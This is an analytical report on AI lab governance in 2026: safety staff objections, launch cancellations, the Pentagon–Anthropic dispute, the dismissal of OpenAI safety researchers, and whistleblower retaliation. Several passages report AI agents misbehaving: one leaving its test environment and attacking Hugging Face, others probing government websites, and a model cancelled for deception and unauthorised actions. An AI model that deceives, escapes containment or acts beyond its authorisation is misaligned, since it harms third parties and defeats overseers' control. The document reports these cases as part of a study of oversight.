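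Jain's share in the decision is harder to establish. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns "voiced by its researchers", so staff raised the problem, and Jain defended the outcome in public. There is no public account of who first proposed cancelling the launch, or whether anyone senior wanted to go ahead. The Safety Advisory Group may have reviewed the findings, since OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives it that role, but its advice would not have bound the company's leaders.

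Safety staff therefore supplied the reason for the cancellation, and leaders acted on it when they could have ignored it. This is good evidence that a bad test result can stop a launch at OpenAI, but weaker evidence that safety staff can win an argument there, because they may not have had to argue.

The news came at an awkward time commercially, a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company usually presents new models to the programmers it competes for with Anthropic. Anthropic launched its Sonnet 5.5 model on the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

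The cancellation seems to have done only modest lasting harm to OpenAI's business, though. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Compared with an October launch, customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new top model. Meanwhile they could still use GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old at the time of the cancellation. OpenAI also sold a smaller model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists its replacement at the same prices. By November the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

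No outside commercial party is known to have pushed for the October launch. The outside pressure on record was political and favoured caution, which made it a very good week for a safety team to present bad results. AI executives were about to meet President Trump, a Senate subcommittee was preparing a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety checks. Altman had publicly called for slower AI development earlier in the month.

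In an interview published as WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), former OpenAI director Helen Toner called the delay a good decision but doubted that the public could rely on any lab to weigh risks properly with "a competitor breathing down their neck". David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, was less reassured and announced his resignation within a week of the cancellation, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

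### The August 2026 pause

OpenAI paused a large training run in August 2026, but the pause was less closely tied to an internal risk rating than several reports suggest. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes two developments that together led the company to slow down.

In July, an OpenAI agent left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

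On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack abilities. At that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model. Much of the work on Astra therefore stopped until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems.

OpenAI separately postponed its planned large training run while smaller runs produced more evidence that the resulting model would be aligned. Everything the company had learned that summer explains the delay more accurately than the Astra rating does.

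No employee is on record as having objected, and perhaps nobody needed to. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that, after internal evaluations, it "cannot rule out" critical abilities. Under the framework, as OpenAI applied it, that doubt was enough to slow development, so a tester had only to report an uncertain result. Thiokol's engineers faced the opposite burden of proof before the Challenger launch.

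Leaders backed the slowdown in public. Forkast reports that Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's alignment work, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". OpenAI said the slowdown had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring would add computing equal to about 20 per cent of that needed to run the monitored models.

Investors had reasons to oppose OpenAI's two-week pause in training frontier models. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, relays reports that some shareholders were disappointed with OpenAI's growth. Its revenue had risen 18 per cent in a quarter to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's was more than $11.5 billion, and its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion. But Liu does not report that any investor asked OpenAI to resume training. Altman said that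 the pause would affect later releases but that new models were still coming soon, which must have made the pause easier for investors to accept.

The staff may have influenced the decision without filing an objection. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, had recently left, as had its head of ethics and two others who had led safety or mission teams. Freedman's argument fits Hirschman's point that managers listen to people they could lose. But it is only his opinion, and Axios does not say why the four left.

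The pause was short for Astra itself. OpenAI limited the model's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026) and released the rest on 3 September, 27 days after the rating. The rating changed how OpenAI launched the model and probably delayed the launch.

Anthropic looked at similar risks that month and reached a different conclusion, saying it did not need to pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Outsiders cannot tell whether its staff agreed.

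### The customer Anthropic refused

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best-documented case of a lab resisting an outside commercial party, but the objection came from its chief executive rather than its staff. Anthropic let the American military use its AI model, Claude, and built a version called Claude Gov for national security work. It refused to allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, wanted AI suppliers to accept "all lawful uses".

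Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, and that surveillance on that scale threatened privacy. Pentagon officials said commanders could not rely on software that might decline a lawful task. Claude had already refused some government requests involving threat assessments and intercepted material that described violence, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). Anyone who thinks elected governments should decide how to use weapons will find the Pentagon's argument strong. The usual reply is that a supplier may decide what it sells, and the Pentagon was free to buy from somebody else.

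In February 2026 Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. The designation let the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar its contractors from using Claude for Pentagon work. Anthropic's own Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, about 1 per cent of the revenue it reported for the first half of 2026. The bar on contractors could cost Anthropic more than that.

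Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against the designation under the first law, which narrowly defines a supply chain risk as an adversary that may sabotage or maliciously subvert government systems. She found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI.

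On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, which covers anyone able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology's operation, regardless of malice. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the company's actions mattered, not its motives. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing contract terms. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate".

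Both rulings still stood in late September, and Anthropic was considering a further appeal. The Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but other federal agencies could still buy it.

Anthropic kept its two restrictions and lost the Pentagon as a customer. Its record stock market listing two months later suggests it could afford the loss. A smaller lab, or one facing the same demand from its main cloud provider, might not have survived an equivalent loss. But the Pentagon could do things that no ordinary customer can, such as telling other companies not to use a supplier, so a lab that can withstand that pressure should be able to refuse a partner's launch date.

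The dispute also drew in employees of Anthropic's competitors. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, that urged their own leaders to refuse the same two uses. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind later supported Anthropic's lawsuit in a court filing. It is unusual for employees to support a competitor, but it makes sense if they expected the Pentagon to make the same demand of their own companies next.

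OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Altman said it included limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a few days later OpenAI added clearer wording on surveillance. Staff had objected, but users had also complained loudly, so it's impossible to say whose objections led to the change. When employees raised concerns about the military work, Altman told them they might have views on particular operations, but added, "You don't get to weigh in on that," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*.

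The remark is defensible, since few people would want engineers at a software company to approve air strikes. But it implies that staff objections to a customer's use of the model are futile. OpenAI's staff had asked for a refusal and got better wording in a contract instead.

### Why some objections worked

The same company tested GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra, under the same chief executive and a version of the same framework. The GPT-4o testers complained about the time they had, while the Astra testers had scores showing that the new model was worse than the old one. An executive can respond to a complaint about time by finding more people or asking for longer days, but after a failed test can only decide whether to launch anyway. If this explains the different outcomes, a lab that cuts testing short also makes its staff less likely to have grounds to stop a launch.

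OpenAI could also cancel GPT-6.1 Astra without anyone's permission, but it had been unable to stop Microsoft's test in India. Anthropic had partial control, since it could withhold permission for the two uses but had no say over what the Pentagon did with another company's model.

OpenAI also had less to lose by waiting in September 2026 than in 2024. In 2026 it already had a new flagship on sale, so it gave up an improvement rather than a product line. In 2024, GPT-4o was the main announcement.

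All of these conditions changed together. Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI's models became more dangerous, its tests improved, politicians began to threaten it, and Altman said repeatedly that safety mattered more than speed. There are too few cases to work out how much each change contributed. We would learn most from a case in which a named investor or cloud provider demanded a release, safety staff objected, and the lab sided with its staff, but no such case is public.

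### Public failures and private caution

A sceptic could say that OpenAI slowed down because its agents had embarrassed it, and that staff objections had little to do with the decision. The timing fits that explanation, since the first training halt followed the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the second came on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. There was also outside pressure. Senator Bernie Sanders had warned the labs to act, and TechSpot asks how much his threat influenced the slowdown. AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 people in the technology industry had petitioned the US government to support a slowdown.

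I think this view is right about the training halts but only half right about the models. Sanders posted about his letter on 10 August, three days after the Astra rating, so the letter cannot explain the rating. Astra also played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Public embarrassment did not stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, when the attack was already notorious, yet OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than four weeks later. The most obvious difference between the two models is how they did in internal tests, which involve safety staff.

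The comparison is imperfect because more incidents came to light between the two dates and may have made OpenAI stricter. A public failure makes executives afraid of the next one, and staff test results show which model is likely to cause it. Without the July attack, Jain's department might have produced the same scores and still lost the argument.

An earlier case supports the same conclusion. In July 2025, a year before the attack, OpenAI postponed the release of a model with publicly downloadable weights. Altman said that the team needed more time to test high-risk areas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Aidan Clark, a research leader, pointed out that the company could not withdraw the model once it was out. OpenAI released it the following month. There had been no scandal and no known employee protest, so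 a lab can evidently delay a release for more tests without either.

Defenders of the labs say that most good decisions never become public, which is plausible. Outsiders heard about the 2025 delay because Altman had already announced a date, and about GPT-6.1 Astra because the Wall Street Journal reported it. For each of these cases, there could be several launches that were delayed by two weeks because a tester raised an objection with a manager, and nobody outside would have noticed.

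Bad decisions stay hidden in the same way. The public learned about the GPT-4o tests only because employees talked to reporters, and learned about the India test years after it happened. Some of Liu's sources online also suspected that "paused for safety" could become an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. That seems unlikely for GPT-6.1 Astra, which the Journal described as more capable than its predecessors, but people outside the company can't rule it out for the August pause.

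Labs that want credit for private caution could let someone check it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, as saying that OpenAI has instead tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. A company can have honest objections to a particular audit law, but until it accepts some form of audit, good decisions that outsiders can't see should not count for much as evidence.

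| Case | Objection | Who objected | Outside commercial party documented? | Did leaders back it? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Too little time for tests | Safety staff, mostly unnamed | No; leaders set the date | No | Launched on time |
| Open-weight model, 2025 | High-risk areas needed more tests | Nobody named | No | Yes | Released a month later |
| August 2026 pause | Possible critical cyber abilities; too little evidence of alignment | Nobody named; internal evaluations | No demand; some investors unhappy with growth | Yes | Astra released with limits; largest run postponed |
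| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Deception and unauthorised actions | Researchers; Jain in public | No | Yes | Cancelled; successor out in seven weeks |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons | Amodei | Yes, the customer | Leaders led it | Limits kept, customer lost, courts split |
| OpenAI and the Pentagon, 2026 | The same two uses | Staff at OpenAI; also users | Yes, the customer | Partly | Contract signed, wording tightened |

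## What can speaking up cost a safety researcher?

In both 2020 and 2023, 46 per cent of employees worldwide who had reported misconduct at work said they suffered retaliation afterwards, according to Jaeger on the legal site JD Supra. The figures come from the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's (ECI) Global Business Ethics Survey, one edition of which covered businesses in 42 countries, according to VCU's *Compliance Corner*. Other surveys give quite different figures.

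| Who answered | What they described | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US employees who had reported misconduct, 2013 (ECI) | Retaliation | 22% |
| US employees who had reported misconduct, 2018 release (ECI) | Retaliation | 44% |
| US federal employees whose reports had been traced to them, 2010 | Reprisal or a threat of it | About 36% |
| Employees, 2024 (the accounting firm EY) | Retaliation, or seeing someone suffer for reporting | 16% |
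| Board members, 2024 (EY) | Retaliation, or seeing someone suffer for reporting | About 40% |

ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) reported that retaliation in the US had doubled, though ECI had updated its measures in 2017, which may account for part of the rise. It also found that a record 69 per cent of employees who saw misconduct had reported it, so reporting did not fall as retaliation rose.

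EY's figure for employees is far below ECI's, even though EY included people who had only witnessed the consequences. This is probably because many of the employees EY surveyed had never reported anything. In the same survey, 43 per cent of board members said they had kept quiet about a concern in the past two years, compared with 19 per cent of employees.

These percentages don't measure how likely a safety researcher is to suffer for objecting to a launch. Most of the reports concern ordinary misconduct, and ECI (2021) measures retaliation "perceived by employees". Employees can misjudge whether they have been retaliated against. JD Supra's *When Retaliation Silences Speak-Up Culture* points out that someone who gets a poor appraisal after reporting a fault may have earned it. Someone else may never learn that a manager left them off a good project because of what they said.

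### Why a motive is hard to prove

Suppose 100 employees of a large company have raised concerns, and the company dismisses 5 per cent of its staff each year for ordinary reasons. It would dismiss about five of the 100 in a year even if nobody held their concerns against them. If it dismisses 12, luck is an unlikely explanation, and about seven of them probably lost their jobs because they objected. But nobody can tell which seven, and the company will have a plausible reason for each of the 12 dismissals. An AI lab has too few objectors for a comparison like this to show even that some of them were punished.

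A dismissal can also have two causes. An employee may have broken a rule, and managers may have enforced it only because they were tired of the employee's objections. Proof of the breach is then weak evidence of the managers' motive. Better evidence would be how the company treated people who broke the same rule but had never objected to anything. However, the company holds those records, and a dismissed employee usually loses access even to their own messages.

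Ryan Beiermeister, an OpenAI executive, opposed the company's plan for an "adult mode" in ChatGPT and raised concerns about child safety. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired her within weeks, in January 2026. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised. She denies discriminating against anyone.

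Sayidali and colleagues, who advocate stronger protection for whistleblowers, write that almost no one could prove that this was retaliation. Outsiders can't rule it out either. The timing fits retaliation, but a colleague could also have happened to complain that month. It would help to know when the complaint reached OpenAI, who investigated it, and how the company had dealt with similar complaints about executives who liked the product. Adult mode was OpenAI's own plan, and no outside commercial party is known to have asked for it or for Beiermeister's removal.

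Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI in April 2024 has at least three possible explanations. After an internal investigation, OpenAI fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says the leak was a pretext and that he was fired for taking security concerns to the board, as Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. A third possible explanation is that he was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Sam Altman five months earlier. Nobody has connected the case with a partner or investor.

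Milder costs are even harder to trace. In October 2025, a small nonprofit that had worked on California's AI safety law accused OpenAI of intimidating it. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, publicly criticised the company at what he called "possibly a risk to my whole career" (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). Nothing public links his criticism to the closure of his team four months later, but a colleague who remembered it might well have wondered whether the two were connected.

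### Equity and exit agreements

AI labs pay researchers partly in equity, a stake in the company. Equity normally vests in instalments, which means the employee comes to own each part after a certain time in the job. Unvested equity gives people a reason to stay at the company and on good terms with their managers. If the company can also threaten vested equity, it keeps some power over people who have left.

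A lab can restrict what departing employees say through an exit agreement, a contract it asks them to sign. A confidentiality clause protects secrets, while a non-disparagement clause also forbids criticism, even criticism that is true and based entirely on public information. A former tester bound by a non-disparagement clause could not say that the lab's published safety report was poor.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity when he refused the company's request to accept a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Sayidali and her co-authors write that OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the terms, and that the law gave him little protection at the time.

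This was a cheap way for OpenAI to buy silence, because it used money that employees thought they had already earned. It also made the silence of former staff hard to interpret. Some may have kept quiet to protect their savings, but until the terms became public, people could have taken the small number of critics as a good sign.

Some complaints about these contracts continued after the reversal. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns. A US senator wrote to Altman in August about allegedly illegal non-disclosure agreements and asked for records of any changes to them, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki.

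The exit agreements that leading labs use in late 2026 are poorly documented. OpenAI's retreat in 2024 isn't evidence of the terms at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and a company can change its contracts without announcing it. A lab could resolve the uncertainty about its own terms by publishing its standard exit agreement, without revealing anything about its models.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 changes how equity restrains employees from speaking up. Employees of a private company often have to wait for it to arrange a sale of their shares, as OpenAI was doing in November 2023. Once people are free to sell listed shares without the company's help, it has less of a hold over them after they leave. Unvested shares still give current staff a reason to be careful, and a stronger one if the price rises. Zvi Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #195* that Jacob Coxon, who resigned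 from Anthropic in September with a public warning about AI, pledged around the time of the listing to donate his equity. He had evidently not lost his whole stake by criticising the company.

### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI fired three safety and alignment researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in the same week that it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' findings. The news broke on 2 October. Whoever reported Astra's faults had brought test results to managers, whereas the dispute over these three is mostly about confidential information and contact with outsiders.

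Korbak and Balesni worked on monitorability. Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and people can read it for signs of misbehaviour. This works only while models keep reasoning in words. Balesni, a founding member of the evaluation group Apollo Research, also tested models for misalignment. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up.

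After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, investigate. METR's team spent six days in OpenAI's offices, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. The team included Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research. Korbak was OpenAI's technical point of contact for the investigation, and Balesni also worked on it.

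OpenAI staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report, says that Korbak worried METR would get too little access, while Mia Glaese, a vice-president responsible for research and safety, wanted to protect the company's intellectual property. Korbak talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, a private messaging app. METR's report came out on 26 August.

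Meanwhile, Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He discussed a proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked to see their phones. The staff found that some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate 2 pm meetings and fired them.

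| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports being given | The researcher's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, including through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and he followed the policies as they then stood |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak | He removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |
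| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked IT to remove her access; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |

Korbak says OpenAI gave him no details when it fired him and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings about monitorability, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026). The Associated Press (2026) reports that Balesni thinks OpenAI fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Greenblatt denies leaking to The Information.

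OpenAI's research leaders published their account on 9 October, and Financial Express printed it in full. They said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and "a significant breach of trust" beyond anything the researchers had mentioned. They also said that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the company told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond the work with METR. The company also said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. It did not object to Wang's access to the inbox in itself, it said.

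Korbak, Wang and Balesni had put their side in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two internal advisory bodies. They asked OpenAI to preserve monitorability, to let its researchers talk openly with other safety organisations under clear written rules, and to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors. They also mentioned a rumour about the sharing of a board-level memo, and said nobody at OpenAI had ever raised it with them. OpenAI's leaders said they strongly agreed with the recommendations.

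No cloud provider, investor, customer or business partner is known to have played any part in the dismissals. The commercial interest at stake was OpenAI's own interest in model designs that could help it beat its rivals.

### Which evidence would settle it

In the podcast essay *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argued that the reasons given for the three dismissals looked like pretexts because they were weak and differed from person to person, even though all three meetings took place at the same time. This is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but a single leak inquiry could also turn up three unrelated breaches. Whatever the motive, holding the meetings simultaneously would stop the first person dismissed from warning the other two.

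More depends on how OpenAI chose whom to investigate. If a third of its staff had at some point used an unapproved app or opened an email meant for someone else, an inquiry that looked only at outspoken critics would find many who had broken the rules. Investigators may instead have started from a log of who had opened the documents behind The Information's story, which would favour OpenAI. The security team also questioned other people. If some of them had used disappearing messages with METR's investigators and kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain why it treated them differently.

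There should be records of several of the disputed facts. OpenAI says its policies are clear, while the researchers say the company was still writing the rules for the METR investigation during the investigation itself. The dated policies would show who is closer to the truth. Records should also show whether anyone authorised Balesni to talk to Greenblatt. Wang says she first asked IT to remove her access almost a year earlier. The request and the mail logs would show whether she did and how often she opened the executive's messages.

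The Signal chats were deleted, so OpenAI and the researchers may both be unable to show whether they contained secrets. Korbak says that disappearing messages are a basic security precaution in Silicon Valley, which is a fair reply to the suggestion that only someone with something to hide would use them.

The most important missing evidence is the further breach of trust that OpenAI has not described. Balesni has invited the company to write directly to the three with any specific concerns. Doing so would address part of OpenAI's argument about privacy, though the company might still need to protect other employees or the information itself. OpenAI could let someone independent read the whole file, including any messages in which managers discussed the three before the inquiry began, and publish only a conclusion.

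Twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI on 29 October to ask for some of this evidence. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, they asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They gave OpenAI until 13 November to respond, but no reply has become public.

The same letter cites a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that models could ship on time. That pressure came from OpenAI's own leaders. There is no public account of what happened to the two employees. If they have since done well at the company, that would be evidence that staff can safely warn managers even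 when it is unsafe to contact outsiders.

### The employer's case

An AI lab has good reasons to be strict about secrets. The design of a new model can be valuable to a competitor, and a leaked design could help a less careful developer build something dangerous. In October, Anthropic gave METR's staff access to its systems much like that of its employees. It told its own staff to share information with METR but not model architectures, because these carried a high risk of leaking.

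OpenAI also faces security threats beyond careless conversations. On 13 October the US Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive meeting room. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* reports that employees had been telling management since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022 that internal security was too weak. The arrest came after the dismissals and has no known connection with them. But some OpenAI staff wanted the company to take security more seriously, and a company that takes security seriously will sometimes have to dismiss people their colleagues like.

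Safety researchers need to see unreleased models and incident records that most employees never see, and some have to discuss them with outsiders. No written policy can cover every such conversation, so managers have to rely on the researcher's judgement. A manager who stops trusting that judgement may have to remove the researcher from the job, even if no single mistake was serious.

A company cannot promise never to dismiss someone who has raised a concern, because anyone who expected to lose their job could then protect it by objecting to the next launch. It can make the narrower promise to treat an objector who breaks a rule exactly as it would treat anyone else who broke it. Employees can believe this promise only if they know the rule and can find out how the company applies it.

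Mowshowitz, who is generally critical of OpenAI, accepts that a company with good reasons for dismissing someone may face legal, ethical and practical difficulties in publishing them. OpenAI's silence is therefore weak evidence that it lacked good reasons. The silence also leaves employees to guess why a colleague was dismissed, possibly wrongly.

### How a dismissal silences other people

In the invented example, an employee backed by managers spoke up because the expected benefit of 20 exceeded the expected loss of 6. The employee had a 10 per cent chance of facing retaliation, which would have meant a loss of 60.

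Now suppose the company fires a colleague who had raised similar concerns and gives only a vague reason. The employee thinks it equally likely that the colleague broke a serious rule and that managers wanted to get rid of a critic. The employee's own risk is still 10 per cent in the first case, but the employee puts it at 60 per cent in the second. The average is 35 per cent, which raises the expected cost to 21, so the employee keeps quiet.

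The company may have been justified, in which case speaking up is as safe as it was before. The employee stays silent anyway because they can't tell whether the company was justified or was punishing a critic. Better evidence could change that decision. If it convinced the employee that the chance of punishment having been the reason was only one in four, the risk would be 22.5 per cent, the expected loss would be 13.5, and speaking up would again seem worthwhile.

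When a company gives vague reasons for a dismissal, its staff may also avoid more than they need to. An employee who hears that a colleague was fired for sending a particular document to a competitor knows not to do that, but one who hears only about "sensitive information" may stop answering METR's emails. Korbak and his colleagues argue in their letter that if conduct that was normal last month is now a ground for dismissal, everyone has to guess what is allowed. But giving a specific reason can hurt a company too. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly which action he was fired for, and Mowshowitz thinks the explanation made the company look worse.

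There is little evidence that OpenAI's staff are speaking up less. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns, but he is a party to the dispute, and the people who contact him probably sympathise with him. Nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff from before and after October. A drop in internal objections would not prove much, since staff might have less to object to.

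A company that dismisses someone for leaking wants other people to leak less, so some of this effect is intended. The dismissal does harm when people who would never leak also stop raising concerns with their managers or with auditors the company invited in. To deter leaks without discouraging those concerns, the company would need written rules, as the three researchers requested, on which outsiders staff may talk to, what they may say and which apps they may use. Publicly praising an employee who had recently embarrassed the company by following those rules would probably also help.

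### Talking to the new assessors

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to back away from outside evaluators. OpenAI kept the relationships, and on 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes these as the first stage of a larger plan. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that all three researchers still called the agreements a retreat from Altman's September promise of employee-like access.

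The dismissals probably did not cause that retreat. Balesni says that in the week he left, auditors were haggling with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and that the talks sounded nothing like what Altman had promised. If so, the retreat had begun while the three still worked there.

The agreements affect any employee who wants to tell an assessor something. Apollo's staff may discuss confidential matters only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm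 something.

OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that the industry has no standard for such arrangements yet. It says it expects to deepen them. The rules have a security rationale, since secrets can easily leak in unrecorded conversations. But a nervous tester who wants to tell Apollo about a rushed evaluation would first have to let OpenAI know about the conversation. Homewood and colleagues had hoped that staff would tell outside reviewers things they had not told senior managers, which is much less likely if managers know who is talking.

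The dispute reached the assessors in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said publicly that OpenAI was not giving his team the promised access and was treating one part of a model's training as the whole scope of the assessment. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that this was only the initial access and that Meinke had misrepresented it. Chen also said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were continuing. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused. Meinke could complain in public without risking a job at OpenAI, though Apollo may want the company to renew its contract.

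## When do staff resign, sign open letters or go public?

Employees usually have to resign before they can criticise their lab as freely as an outside assessor can. A few speak out and keep their jobs, and others sign an open letter with so many colleagues that no single name stands out. Researchers know more about why people raise concerns with their managers than about why they take them outside the organisation.

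Kaptein's *From Inaction to External Whistleblowing* (a 2009 working paper, published as a journal article in 2011) surveyed 5,065 US adults working for organisations with at least 200 employees. Respondents read a list of 37 kinds of wrongdoing, then rated how far they agreed that they would respond in each of five ways.

| Response to wrongdoing | Average agreement (1 to 5) | Variation that ethical culture accounted for |
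| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell a manager | 4.00 | 23% |
| Try to resolve it directly | 3.35 | 5% |
| Call an ethics hotline | 3.31 | 10% |
| Tell someone outside | 2.21 | 6% |
| Do nothing | 1.93 | 10% |

Ethical culture here means employees' ratings of eight aspects of their workplace, such as whether managers set a good example, whether people can discuss problems openly and whether wrongdoers face consequences. Better ratings on most of these were associated with more willingness to tell a manager and, weakly, with less willingness to tell an outsider. Managers at a lab with an excellent culture would probably hear more concerns from staff, but staff could still go public.

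Transparency, meaning how visible wrongdoing is inside the organisation, seemed to have the opposite effect. Once Kaptein allowed for the other seven aspects, employees in more transparent workplaces were more inclined to report wrongdoing outside the organisation. The suggested reason is that people see little point in telling managers what they already know. That would fit a dispute over a launch, where executives have usually seen the test results. But without that adjustment the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and transparency overlapped heavily with the other aspects, so the reversal may be a statistical artefact.

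People who were more inclined to do nothing were also more inclined to tell an outsider (a correlation of 0.34). Low confidence in internal reporting may explain both. If so, a lab shouldn't assume that a quiet team is content, because a tester who says nothing in launch meetings may eventually write to a journalist.

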